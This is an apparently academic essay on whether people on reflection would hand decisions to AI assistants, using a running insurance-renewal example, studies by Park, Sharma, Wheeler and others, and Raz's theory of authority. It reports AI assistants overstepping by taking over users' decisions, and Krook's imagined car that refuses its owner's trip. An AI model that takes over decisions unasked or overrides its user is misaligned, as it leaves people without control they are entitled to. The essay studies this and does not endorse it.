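If the woman asks an AI assistant instead of her sister to choose a plan, she has to trust the company that trained it as well as the assistant itself. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the term "stacked delegation" for cases where an organisation delegates judgement to an AI system whose limits another company has set. Park writes about businesses, but a household has even less say over a software company than a business does.

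Whether the woman should delegate depends heavily on how likely the seller is to steer her assistant. The threat of her leaving should make steering less likely, since it can influence the maker even if it doesn't affect the software, but she may be paying too little for it to have much effect. When Wheeler and colleagues asked people what they would pay each month for an AI to do various tasks, the median answer was $5, and about 30% of answers were zero. If she pays $60 a year, the company could well earn more from an insurer's commission on one policy than from her subscription.

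A maker also has an interest in her approval, because companies use people's ratings of answers to train their assistants. This training could favor an assistant that takes over whenever someone seems to want it to. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that tempted Claude to overstep, for example by answering a moral question for the user instead of helping the user think about it. Then they had the preference model choose among up to 32 of Claude's answers to each. Its choices overstepped about as often as Claude's answers did on average.

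So this kind of training neither pushed Claude strongly towards taking over people's decisions nor held it back. The result is rough, because the AI that graded the answers sometimes judged nearly identical ones differently. It also counted some advice as harmless only because the answer ended with a phrase like "but you know best".

### Formal and real authority

The woman can insist on approving every renewal, and she can dismiss the assistant whenever she likes. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, held by whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. Park applies this to AI decision support, where a system that draws up the options and describes the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though a manager still signs off. If the assistant cuts forty plans to three and recommends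 one, the woman has formal authority over the renewal, but her approval may have little effect on which plan she gets.

Park used 20 business dilemmas to test how far users can shift such a system's choices. Each offered a cautious option that fits what AI companies train for and a riskier one that would help the business. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the plant can keep producing while monitoring it or stop to look for the source. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times in neutral terms and 50 more times under each of three pressures, such as a warning that the company would probably go bankrupt within months. The models were small versions of GPT and Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after its instruction and alignment training.

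| Model | Dilemmas where it favored the cautious option at first | Cases where pressure reversed this |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Park also derives how far a system has to move before its recommendation flips. If it chooses the cautious option with probability p, its distance from an even split is

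½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. In Park's model, the maker's training fixes how far users can shift the system in a given situation. Nobody outside the companies that make GPT and Claude can observe this limit for their systems. Pressure reversed the trained Llama's choice in two of the four dilemmas with the shortest distances and in none of the nine with the longest, as Park's model predicts.

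Park concludes that organisations can't solve this problem with better prompts. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because Park deliberately kept the prompts simple and tried only three kinds of pressure, each described briefly. A manager who explained her priorities at length might have done better. Firmness can also be a virtue in a delegate, since someone who abandons food safety as soon as money is tight is a bad person to leave in charge of a factory. A woman who knows she cuts corners might choose an assistant because it won't.

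The woman should be more concerned that training changed whose interests Llama put first. Park asked Llama to rank the interests of five groups in eight business decisions. Before training, it put shareholders first in 69% of answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Neither ranking is obviously wrong, but someone who adopts the system also adopts its ranking, probably without knowing it.

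A household assistant might be similarly biased towards caution and always choose the low-deductible insurance plan, which Liu and Sydnor found was often the worse deal. The woman might never notice, since a cautious choice of insurance looks responsible.

How much work it takes her to keep control depends on what she is checking. One person in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues wanted an AI to cancel a subscription and then show proof, which takes only a glance to check. To check that the assistant picked the best plan, the woman would have to compare the plans herself, which is the work she was trying to avoid. She could ask a second assistant from another company, but the two may have the same bias. GPT and Claude both chose the cautious option every time Park asked them in neutral terms, so a manager would have learned little from their agreement on those dilemmas.

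### Choice engines

Sunstein's own proposal for AI leaves the final decision with the person. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers choose and that the law might authorise or even require. They could supply missing information and counter behavioral biases that lead people to impose costs on their future selves (internalities). The woman who hires a $300 adviser tonight because the bill comes later is imposing such a cost, and a choice engine could show her both totals side by side. It could also nudge or require her to take into account externalities, the costs that her choice imposes on other people. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants them to keep a high degree of freedom of choice.

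He concedes that choice engines might have biases, either the familiar human ones or new ones that nobody can anticipate. Whoever runs them might be poorly informed, or might use them to exploit people's ignorance and biases. The engines could also deceive or manipulate people, so he thinks legal safeguards are necessary.

A critic could reply that freedom of choice here is mostly formal authority. Whether or not it is honest, an engine that ranks the plans and words the warnings has a lot of influence over someone who is free to ignore it. Correcting internalities also requires a view about which of a person's selves is right. A woman who spends money now and has less later may be short-sighted, or she may have good reason to think she'll enjoy it more now. Sunstein's complaint about employers that, for people's own good, make them choose would also apply to an engine that overruled her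 about her own future. His case for requiring people to consider externalities is easier to defend, since that requirement protects others.

A choice engine is also less helpful to someone tired of choosing, because good advice can make choosing take longer, as it did in the insurance trial by Bundorf and colleagues. She could save time by taking whatever the engine ranks first, but if she does this regularly, she is using it as a delegate. Legal safeguards that assume an attentive reader wouldn't protect her very well.

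### Delegation in economic games

People were handing decisions to chatbots before AI assistants could manage their finances. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, had 2,905 people play five economic games in pairs for real money. The games included the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In some versions, one player in each pair could hand their decisions to ChatGPT. These players delegated 38% of the time when the other player would know about it and 42% of the time when they wouldn't.

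Players who knew they were facing ChatGPT made lower offers and were less trusting and less cooperative than with a person. Dvorak and colleagues estimate that this lowered average earnings by 6%, even though each ChatGPT decision still affected a real person's payoff. Unfair treatment of an AI delegate can therefore affect the people involved even if the AI doesn't feel it. The loss didn't appear when players couldn't tell whom they were facing. This complicates the case for disclosure rules, and may explain why people delegated slightly more when nobody could see whether they had.

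Some players could personalise ChatGPT beforehand by answering seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred novelty or reliability. This didn't make them delegate more. Participants also doubted that the personalised version represented the other person adequately, rating it just below the middle of the scale. An assistant with access to years of someone's bank statements would have far more information about that person than seven answers provide.

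The experiment's strength is that people's choices affected their payments. They often delegated to ChatGPT even though it had no obvious expertise in games that take a minute to understand. But the experiment doesn't show why. Some may have wanted to avoid responsibility, and others may have been curious about a new chatbot. Choices made in a few minutes, with small sums and a stranger, are also weak evidence of what people would delegate after thinking about it for a week.

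### Deference and disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues studied what people hand over to AI without an experimenter asking them to. They used AI systems to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from mid-December 2025, and did not read them individually. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which sells Claude, and this gave them access to data that outsiders don't have. The other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

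By their definition, an interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it leaves her with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't her own, or actions that don't fit her values. In their example, a person who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her views, the interaction disempowers her to some degree, even though she could have written the comment herself.

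They distinguish deference from disempowerment and do not consider it a problem in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which somebody else has authority. Deference becomes disempowering only when it distorts what people believe, value or do. By this standard, the woman is not disempowered if her assistant chooses the plan that fits her values, even if she never looks at it. This agrees with Sunstein's view that handing over a decision can be an exercise of autonomy.

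Sharma and colleagues couldn't make the same distinction in their measurements because people's values are seldom visible in a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has this potential with every patient, and whether it leads to harm depends on how the doctor uses it. On their scale for actions, the lowest level covers help with technical or low-stakes tasks, and the highest covers people who outsource many decisions in different parts of their lives. "Run my finances from now on" would probably rate as at least moderate, however carefully the woman had thought about it.

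Severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software. People most often had Claude write messages in their personal relationships, which they appeared to send unchanged. The argument that delegation saves time and avoids errors is weakest for these decisions. Part of the contrast with software, though, arises because the scale gives technical help the lowest rating by design.

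Regret is the closest evidence in the data of users having second thoughts. Some users later said that a message they had sent hadn't sounded like them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. That is roughly one for every fifty conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorted action. The true number is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice. Regret also depends on how things turned out, so someone whose partner replied kindly to the same message would have had little reason to reconsider it.

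In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings were much lower when users had shown signs of regretting an action. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may expose a weakness in training assistants on short-term preferences, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". We can't tell which from the ratings alone, because people give them before they know how things will turn out. They are evidence of what users wanted at the time, which is much closer to stated intent than to reflective intent.

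### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, from booking travel to helping someone in distress. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Like Sunstein's survey, this sets aside whether the AI is capable of the task.

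| Area | Wanted the AI to do all of it | Wanted it to do none |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |
| All nine areas | 15.0% | 16.0% |

Both extreme answers were more common than average for personal finance, so people seem to disagree about money more than about most things. An assistant would be wrong about roughly one person in six if it assumed everyone wanted to keep control of their finances, and about rather more if it assumed everyone wanted to hand them over.

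Wheeler and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, and this was the strongest link they found. People who feared that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Concern about privacy was high for finance, but it didn't predict how much people would delegate once the analysis accounted for trust and the other factors. If a wish to delegate rests mostly on trust, it is only as well informed as that trust, which could be a poor guide if the assistant itself encourages it.

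Wheeler and colleagues conclude from people's written comments that many want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does most of the work but a person keeps control of the important decisions. Some people asked for exactly this, including one who wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. But people explicitly asked for the right to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8% of the comments, whereas in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The others may have taken the right to overrule the AI for granted, or may not have thought about it, and these two possibilities have very different implications for what they'd want on reflection.

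In the survey, 84% of answers gave the AI at least a little of the task, so it is unlikely that people reject delegation as such. Respondents had no pile of paperwork in front of them, which makes their answers better evidence in that respect than a request made at nine in the evening with work still to do. But they were imagining the agents, and had no particular company or record of errors to assess. Most of them also liked AI already, and Wheeler and colleagues warn that people may change their minds once they have dealt with a real agent's mistakes.

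### Taking advice and letting an AI act

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026; a different Park) asked the same people about both advice and action in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a presentation, with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favored, for reasons that fitted those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons that didn't fit, and the third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option.

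When participants said which adviser they would want to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that argued for the opposite option, 31% to the one that fully agreed with them, and 29% to the one that agreed but gave the wrong reasons. When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, they had no clear favorite. People may value an adviser that challenges them without wanting it to act for them. The finding is tentative, because Park and colleagues inferred the option participants favored from the questionnaire and never asked them what they would have done.

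The change from advice to action made more difference. Participants considered six tasks, including answering an apology, dividing a charity donation and screening job candidates. They declined all three advisers in 12% of cases when asked whom they would consult, and in 38% when asked whom they would let act for them. They refused about as often for personal matters as for decisions that affected strangers. So participants sometimes refused to let even an AI that reasoned from their own values act for them, although in most cases they would have let one of the three do so.

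Park and colleagues also found that people with stronger value priorities were more likely to refuse AI help with advice or with drafting a message. They found no clear relationship for letting an AI act, which people in every group often refused. The choices were hypothetical, and participants chose an adviser for the new tasks without seeing what it would do. More information about the adviser might have made them more or less willing to hand over a task.

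An experiment could better test what people want on reflection by letting them delegate a real decision, such as an insurance renewal, and then showing them what the assistant chose and what it overlooked. A few weeks later, when the participants were rested, researchers would ask whether they wanted to delegate again. If most said yes, it would be much harder to attribute their first request only to tiredness or ignorance.

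## The argument that reflection can favour handing decisions to AI

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but the main argument about reflective intent doesn't depend on it. The reassuring reply to gradual disempowerment is that an AI that followed people's reflective intent would decline to take over their decisions. This claim covers every handover, so one exception would refute it. The argument that exceptions exist has five steps.

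1. An intent-aligned AI does what its principal would want on reflection.
2. Reflection covers how to decide as well as what to decide.
3. In some areas, people who reflect on how to decide will prefer an AI delegate.
4. In those areas, their reflective intent supports a requested takeover.
5. So reflective intent is no general safeguard against handing decisions to AI.

The conclusion follows if the first four steps are true, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them.

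### Whether an aligned AI follows reflection

Christiano's definition of intent alignment leaves open which sense of "want" counts. A critic could therefore reject the first step and say that an aligned assistant should do what the woman asks at nine in the evening. That would make the handover easier, because the assistant would run her finances without considering whether she had thought about it. People who hope alignment will prevent gradual disempowerment therefore need the first step at least as much as their critics do.

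A designer could also require both, so that the assistant takes over only if the woman asks it to and would still want it to on reflection. This version is the most protective because it blocks careless requests and prevents an assistant from taking over uninvited on the grounds that she would like the result. It still allows the handover when her request and her considered judgement agree. Any version that relies on reflection is weaker if the assistant has influenced her thinking.

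### Whether reflection covers how to decide

According to the reassuring reply, people would refuse, on reflection, to let AI decide, which is a judgement about who should decide. So someone who gives this reply can't object that reflection concerns only what a person wants to end up with, such as a cheap plan with good cover, and not who picks it. If reflection didn't cover who should decide, it couldn't count against a handover either.

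People also often think carefully about how to decide. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe making such second-order decisions as one of a constitution's most important tasks. Its drafters usually have more time for careful thought than someone filling in a tax form, and much of what they write settles who will decide what.

### One exception and what it refutes

Hardly anyone who lets a calculator do long division would regret it after thinking it over. Driverless cars are a closer case, since a calculator isn't AI. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025), an essay that opposes handing our decisions to AI, cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. A commuter could study these figures, ask who paid for the analysis, and still ride to work in the car.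 The woman could likewise leave her insurance renewal to her assistant if she had good evidence that it was sound.

A critic who claims that reflection always leads people to reject a handover would have to say that none of these people has really reflected. That would be hard to show without defining reflection as something that always ends in refusal.

The examples are consistent with a weaker claim, that reflection usually opposes handing decisions to AI. This could be true, but it depends on how we count decisions. Suppose an assistant could take over 1,000 of a household's decisions a year, and that on reflection the household would hand over 970 small ones and keep 30 large ones (the numbers are invented). Reflection would then favour handing over most of the decisions, but if we weight them by their importance to the household, it might usually oppose the handover. Neither count measures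 the effect on society. Kulveit and colleagues think people steer the economy partly by choosing what to buy, and many of the household's purchases would be among the 970.

The balance can also shift as AI improves. In the insurance example, the woman who had practised choosing plans gained only $35 a year from a sound delegate that chose wrongly 20% of the time. If it chose wrongly 5% of the time, she would gain $95. So even if people would usually decide, on reflection, against relying on this year's assistants, that might not be true of next year's.

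A person may also prefer an AI delegate in some area without supporting, on reflection, the full takeover they asked for. "Run my finances and stop asking me" covers the phone bill, the pension and perhaps the sale of the house. On reflection, the woman might prefer the assistant for the bills, her sister for the pension and herself for the house. An assistant that followed her reflective intent would then take over only the bills. The argument still holds, because the assistant would be making some of her decisions, but it supports much narrower handovers than people can ask for in a sentence.

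### The reflector who has no need of help

A harder objection is that idealised reflection removes the reasons for delegating. The woman wants to delegate because she is short of time and knows little about insurance. But to find her reflective intent, we imagine her with plenty of time and good information, so we are asking someone who doesn't need a delegate whether she wants one.

If the woman in the invented example had unlimited time and complete knowledge, choosing for herself would cost her nothing instead of $380, and even a sound delegate would have nothing to offer her. The idealised people in the later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal would have just as little use for an assistant. They might still want relief from responsibility or boredom, but those reasons would support far fewer handovers.

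Reflective intent assumes much less than that, so the objection is weaker here, but it still applies. If the woman needs a free Saturday to reflect properly, she could spend that Saturday choosing the plan instead.

### Copying an ideal self or taking its advice

The objection assumes that a person ought to want whatever her ideal self would want for itself. Railton's account of what is good for a person, in *Moral Realism* (1986), avoids this assumption. He imagines that A, an ordinary person, becomes A+, who has full information, a perfect imagination and no faults in reasoning about means and ends. We then ask A+ what he would want his ordinary self to want if he were back in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what he wants for himself.

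Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, whether or not the informed Lonnie was thirsty himself.

*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes this as a way of avoiding the conditional fallacy. The fallacy is to define something by what would be true under a certain condition when that condition would change the thing being defined. Suppose we say that a person really wants only what she would want if she knew everything. Someone who knew everything would not want to look anything up, so it would follow that nobody really wants information. The objection to delegating makes the same mistake. A person with unlimited time doesn't want help that saves time, but it doesn't follow that a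 busy person has no good reason to want it.

The philosopher Michael Smith drew a similar distinction between two models of reasons for action, as Johnson (1997) explains in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*. On the example model, people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they were rational. On the advice model, which Smith prefers, they have reason to do what their rational selves would advise them to do. Smith's best-known case is a squash player who feels so humiliated by losing that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would feel no rage and would walk over to shake hands. But the real player might hit his opponent if he got that close, so a sensible adviser would tell him to leave the court.

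If the woman copied her ideal self, she would try to compare all forty plans without the time or knowledge to do it well. If she took its advice instead, she might well hand the renewal over, because the advice would take into account how little time she has and how good the assistant is. Her ideal self would also tell her to avoid the assistant if the seller was steering it. Railton holds that facts about the actual person, A, determine what the idealised self, A+, would want for A, according to Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of his collected essays. So the woman's dislike of paperwork and her lack of practice both count.

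### What the appeal to advice costs

The adviser may know too much to recommend a delegate. A fully informed Lonnie doesn't tell Lonnie to see a doctor, because he already knows the cure. Likewise, a fully informed version of the woman would know which plan was best and tell her to buy it. The adviser would recommend delegating only if we assume an adviser who knows how well the woman and the assistant choose but not which plan is best, or if we ask for a policy on decisions that haven't come up yet. Both seem reasonable. A person can learn a good deal about an assistant's record in a weekend, though not what each of forty plans would cost her given next year's illnesses. But we are then choosing how much the adviser knows, and that choice affects whether the advice favours delegation.

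The reassuring reply fails even if the adviser is all-knowing. Suppose the assistant works out that the woman's ideal self would tell her to buy plan 17, and buys it. The assistant has then made the decision. She would keep the decision only if her ideal self also wanted her to be the one who chooses, which is what the reply was meant to establish.

It's also unclear whether advice from such a distance still expresses what the woman wants. Johnson argues that Smith faces a dilemma. If the model ties reasons to advice, it disconnects them from what would motivate the person, and if it ties them to motivation, it becomes the same as the example model. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the advice depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology that it can't provide reasons unconnected with her. Tubert's reply seems right about insurance, where the adviser would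 start from the woman's budget and boredom. It's also easy to test, because someone can tell her the advice and the reasons for it. If she still isn't moved, it's doubtful that the advice is her reflective intent.

*Swimming Upstream* argues that Smith fails to explain reasons in terms of an ideally rational self. Even if that is right, the argument about delegation could still hold, because it requires only a sensible way to work out what one person would want for herself, not a theory of what reasons are.

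Another problem is that an adviser who knows a person's weaknesses may recommend things she would hate. If the woman panics about money, her ideal self might prefer that she had no say in it at all. The argument that supports granting her request could therefore also support taking decisions away from someone who never asked. This is a strong reason to require both that a person asks to hand over her decisions and that she would still want to on reflection.

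*On the limits of idealized values* goes further and doubts that an idealised self has any special authority. A person can choose how much weight to give hypothetical versions of herself, and she can't forever try to approximate the person she would become, because she has to create herself along the way. On this view, following one's ideal self resembles delegating to it, and the actual person has to decide how far to do so. This weakens the reassuring reply more than the case for delegating, because the reply uses the ideal self to overrule what the woman says, whereas someone defending her request can point to what she asked for.

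### Raz's test for following someone else's judgement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for when a person should follow another's judgement instead of her own. His theory, the service conception of authority, holds that authorities exist to serve the people under them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains its two main conditions. The normal justification thesis requires that a person would act better on the reasons she already has by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, doing what the reasons support matters more than deciding for herself.

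In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Members want the club to run well, and the board is better placed to judge how to achieve that. A member with no interest in water slides can easily leave the ban to the board. But if she cared so much about it that deciding for herself was an important exercise of her autonomy, the independence condition might fail, and the board might then have no authority over her on it.

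Raz also holds that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons the authority has already considered. The member isn't meant to weigh the ban against her children's fun, since the board has done that. Raz describes the reason such a directive gives as "winning not by weight but by kind". Following an authority saves effort because of this replacement. If the woman compared all forty plans again whenever her assistant recommended one, she would lose that saving and be treating the recommendation only as advice.

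Her renewal meets both conditions if the assistant is sound. She already wants good cover at a low price, the assistant makes fewer mistakes than she does, and she doesn't care about having picked the plan herself.

Suppose the woman has to choose between a care home and her own spare room for her mother, who can no longer live alone. An assistant with access to the family's accounts and medical letters, and to the outcomes for thousands of similar families, might predict better than she could which arrangement they would regret less. The normal justification thesis could then hold. But her mother might reasonably be hurt that software had made the decision. Thinking it through is also part of how the woman works out what she owes her mother, and she will have to live with having made the choice. So the independence condition fails, however good the assistant's predictions are. She could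 still have the assistant find out what care homes cost and how long their waiting lists are.

Many decisions fall between these two. Raz concedes that deciding correctly and deciding for oneself may be too different to compare, which would leave it undetermined whether a person is subject to the authority. The household budget may be such a case, because it is tedious but also makes a couple settle what matters to them. The cost rule treats a wish to keep the decision as one more factor to weigh against time and errors, whereas for Raz that wish can settle the matter even when the delegate is far better at deciding.

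### Applying the test to AI

Raz's theory doesn't fit AI assistants perfectly, because he writes about authorities that impose duties. An assistant that buys the woman a policy hasn't ordered her to do anything, and she has no duty to keep it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law-making, draws from Raz the useful point that people must be able to tell what a directive requires without weighing the reasons for it. An assistant that writes "plan 17 looks best, though plan 9 suits many people like you" fails this condition, because she can't act on the message without going back to the plans.

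*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's theory to AI in government. It distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. An AI that predicts family outcomes well might have theoretical authority over the woman's beliefs about her mother but no practical authority over what she does.

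Even for beliefs, it is disputed whether an AI's judgement should replace a person's own. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities", but argues against letting their outputs replace a user's own reasons. He considers uncritical deference to AI systems especially risky because they are opaque, their authority reinforces itself, and they give few signs when they fail. He prefers a total evidence view, on which people weigh an AI's output alongside everything else they know. This keeps them in practice at using their own judgement and gives them a reason to oversee the system.

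Lange admits that this is demanding, which is a serious drawback for someone tired of making decisions. His view suits a doctor reading a scan, whose job is to judge, much better than a woman with a renewal notice. She could apply his view once, to decide whether the assistant is any good, and then let the assistant choose.

Quigley, criticising Raz, argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people drop when they have reason to, is likely to lead to better outcomes than the complete deference Raz describes. Raz justifies authority by its results, so this counts against his view by his own standard. The woman could take a similar middle course and let her assistant's choices stand unless something looks wrong. She would save most of the time and catch a plan that cost $900 too much, but she would miss a loss of $60 because nothing would look wrong.

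Raz also says that a person must be able to know that the conditions hold, through an inquiry whose length depends on how much she stands to gain. Placani doubts that people can always know this. She argues that when an authority passes the normal justification thesis, people have a reason to act as if it were legitimate, which is different from a reason to believe that it is. In an example she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a man believes that a very tall ladder is stable but still refuses to rely on it until he has checked, because a fall would be so bad. The woman could likewise trust her assistant's judgment and still sensibly check it before relying on it for the mortgage.

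Her opinion of the assistant may be mistaken. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that AI systems may acquire informal authority because people believe they are competent, whether or not they are. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links the step-by-step reasoning that some chatbots display to people seeing them as superior thinkers and deferring to them. It holds that people grant authority legitimately when they understand well enough what the technology does, as most people do with a calculator.

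If the seller is steering the assistant and the woman couldn't have known, her mistaken belief explains her request and may excuse it, but on Placani's account it doesn't justify the request. She would have opposed the handover if she had known the facts, so her reflective intent was against it all along.

An assistant can also meet Raz's two conditions without having any right to act. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that whether power is justified depends on who uses it and how, as well as on the ends it serves. A burglar who broke in and renewed the woman's insurance on excellent terms would have no right to do so. Her request does much to give the assistant permission, and she can withdraw it. People subject to a government's AI system have usually made no such request, so the argument for requested takeovers doesn't apply to them.

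The philosopher Robert Wolff would reject the whole approach. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts Raz with Wolff, who held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Someone who agrees with Wolff might conclude that no reflective person would ever do what an AI told her just because it told her to. Raz can reply that she follows the AI because her own reasons favour doing so, and that she remains responsible for that judgement. This reply works well for insurance, but less well if she has handed over so much that she no longer judges anything.

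### Sensible handovers that add up to a loss

Krook accepts most of the argument and finds the result alarming. He imagines an AI that is far more capable than people and acts in their best interests, so he says the problem isn't one of alignment. People hand decisions over because they are tired or overwhelmed, or because the AI is better at making them. Eventually it seems illogical to decide for yourself and end up worse off. Institutions come to prefer the AI's decisions, and people lose the skills they would need to take their decisions back. People then face a choice between freedom with worse outcomes and something like slavery with better ones.

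His example is a driverless car that will do anything to prevent harm, and so might refuse to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy Sunday night. He compares a world run this way to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives someone else control over a person's money and life choices, and in particular to the one Britney Spears was under from 2008 to 2021.

The comparison misses an important difference, since a judge imposes a conservatorship, whereas the woman asks for her assistant. Spears told the court in 2021 that she wanted her life back. The comparison does fit the car that won't go to the party, because that car overrides its owner. But an intent-aligned car would presumably warn her about the rain and then drive if the road was passable.

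Krook also compares dependence on AI with the "happy slaves" of slave owners' propaganda. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Slave owners had a strong motive to misread the singing, so this is good evidence against trusting claims of contentment from people who profit from someone's dependence, which would include an AI company's figures on user satisfaction. But it doesn't show that someone who chose to depend on an assistant, and can stop, must be unhappy or mistaken.

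The essay also assumes that losing autonomy is an existential threat for which nothing can compensate. Many people would, on reflection, accept this about losing all control over their lives, but if it applied to every decision a person hands over, it would rule out using taxis and family doctors. Krook therefore needs to explain how harmless handovers lead to a total loss of control, and he offers two explanations. One is that people lose their skills. He cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The warning is plausible, but the workers were describing their own effort on particular tasks, and people can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it.

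His other argument is that better outcomes make it illogical to decide for oneself, and Raz gives a good reason to reject it. If deciding for herself matters more to the woman than getting the best result, as it probably does with her mother, it isn't illogical for her to accept a somewhat worse outcome. She has to choose between freedom and good results only in decisions where results are all that matter, and there the choice is fairly easy. But this reply depends on people noticing which kind of decision they face, and someone who has delegated for years may have lost the habit.

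Krook is right that each handover in a series can look sensible while the whole series does harm. Suppose the woman manages 20 areas of her life, and handing over any one of them saves her $200 a year. Suppose also that deciding in one area keeps her judgement sharp in the others, so each handover costs her $15 a year in every one of the 20 areas (these numbers are invented too). If she looks only at the area she is handing over, each handover appears to gain her $185 a year. After all 20, she saves $4,000 a year but loses $6,000.

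More reflection would help here. If the woman thought about her life as a whole, she would see that the first handover saves her $200 but costs her $300, and she would refuse it. Since reflection covers how to decide, it can also cover how many decisions to keep. An assistant that considered each request separately would follow her reflective intent badly, even if it got every request right.

The result changes if the harm falls on other people. Suppose a million people each save $200 by handing a decision to AI, and each handover does $300 of harm, spread evenly over all of them. Each person's own handover costs her a small fraction of a cent, so reflecting on her own interests gives her no reason to refuse. But if everyone accepts, everyone is $100 worse off. This is much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A person might still refuse for the sake of others, but refusing would cost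 her $200 and save each of them far less than a cent.

### What this means for relying on intent alignment

An AI that follows reflective intent would still turn down many careless requests, keep the woman involved in decisions like the one about her mother, and notice when her handovers were adding up to more than she wanted. However, it would help with the handovers that seem reasonable to each person but together harm everyone. Anyone who relies on intent alignment to prevent gradual disempowerment therefore needs to show that people would usually reject those handovers on reflection. The surveys and experiments so far, which mostly record what people say or do within a few minutes, don't show this.

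Designers could instead build AI systems that protect people's control whether or not they want it. Mitelut and colleagues propose something similar, with preserving agency as a separate goal. Such a system might limit gradual disempowerment more reliably, but it would also refuse the considered requests of people like the woman with the insurance renewal, and its designers would have to justify a form of choice-requiring paternalism. The case for this seems weak where one person bears the consequences, and stronger where a handover weakens everyone's influence.

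Laws and shared rules might deal with the collective part of the problem more directly. A person can reasonably use a driverless car and vote for a law that keeps human drivers' licences valid, or hand her shopping to an assistant and support limits on how much of a market one company's assistants may control. Her reflective intent could consistently favour both, because the first concerns what she should do given how others behave and the second concerns how everyone should behave. An assistant that served only her private requests would act only on the first, however well it understood her.

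## Limits on what a person can endorse handing over

After long reflection, a person could approve of letting an AI assistant handle their insurance renewal and still be unwilling to hand over the rest of their life. Handovers differ in scope and in whether the person can take them back.

| | She can take it back | She can't take it back |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | The assistant renews a policy | The assistant sells the house |
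| **One area of life** | It runs the household finances until she says otherwise | It controls her savings for good |
| **Nearly everything** | It runs her money, work and friendships, and she can dismiss it | The same, and she has told it to ignore later requests |

Selling the house is a familiar kind of irreversible decision. She can't undo the sale, but she can still dismiss the assistant the next morning, and a sensible assistant would check with her before signing. In the last row, she has given up the power to dismiss the assistant.

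The reasons for delegating don't apply equally to every decision. A person saves more time with each area she hands over, but she doesn't gain more reason to trust the assistant. She can look up its record on insurance, but it has no comparable record on whether she should move closer to her mother, because nobody can say which answers were right.

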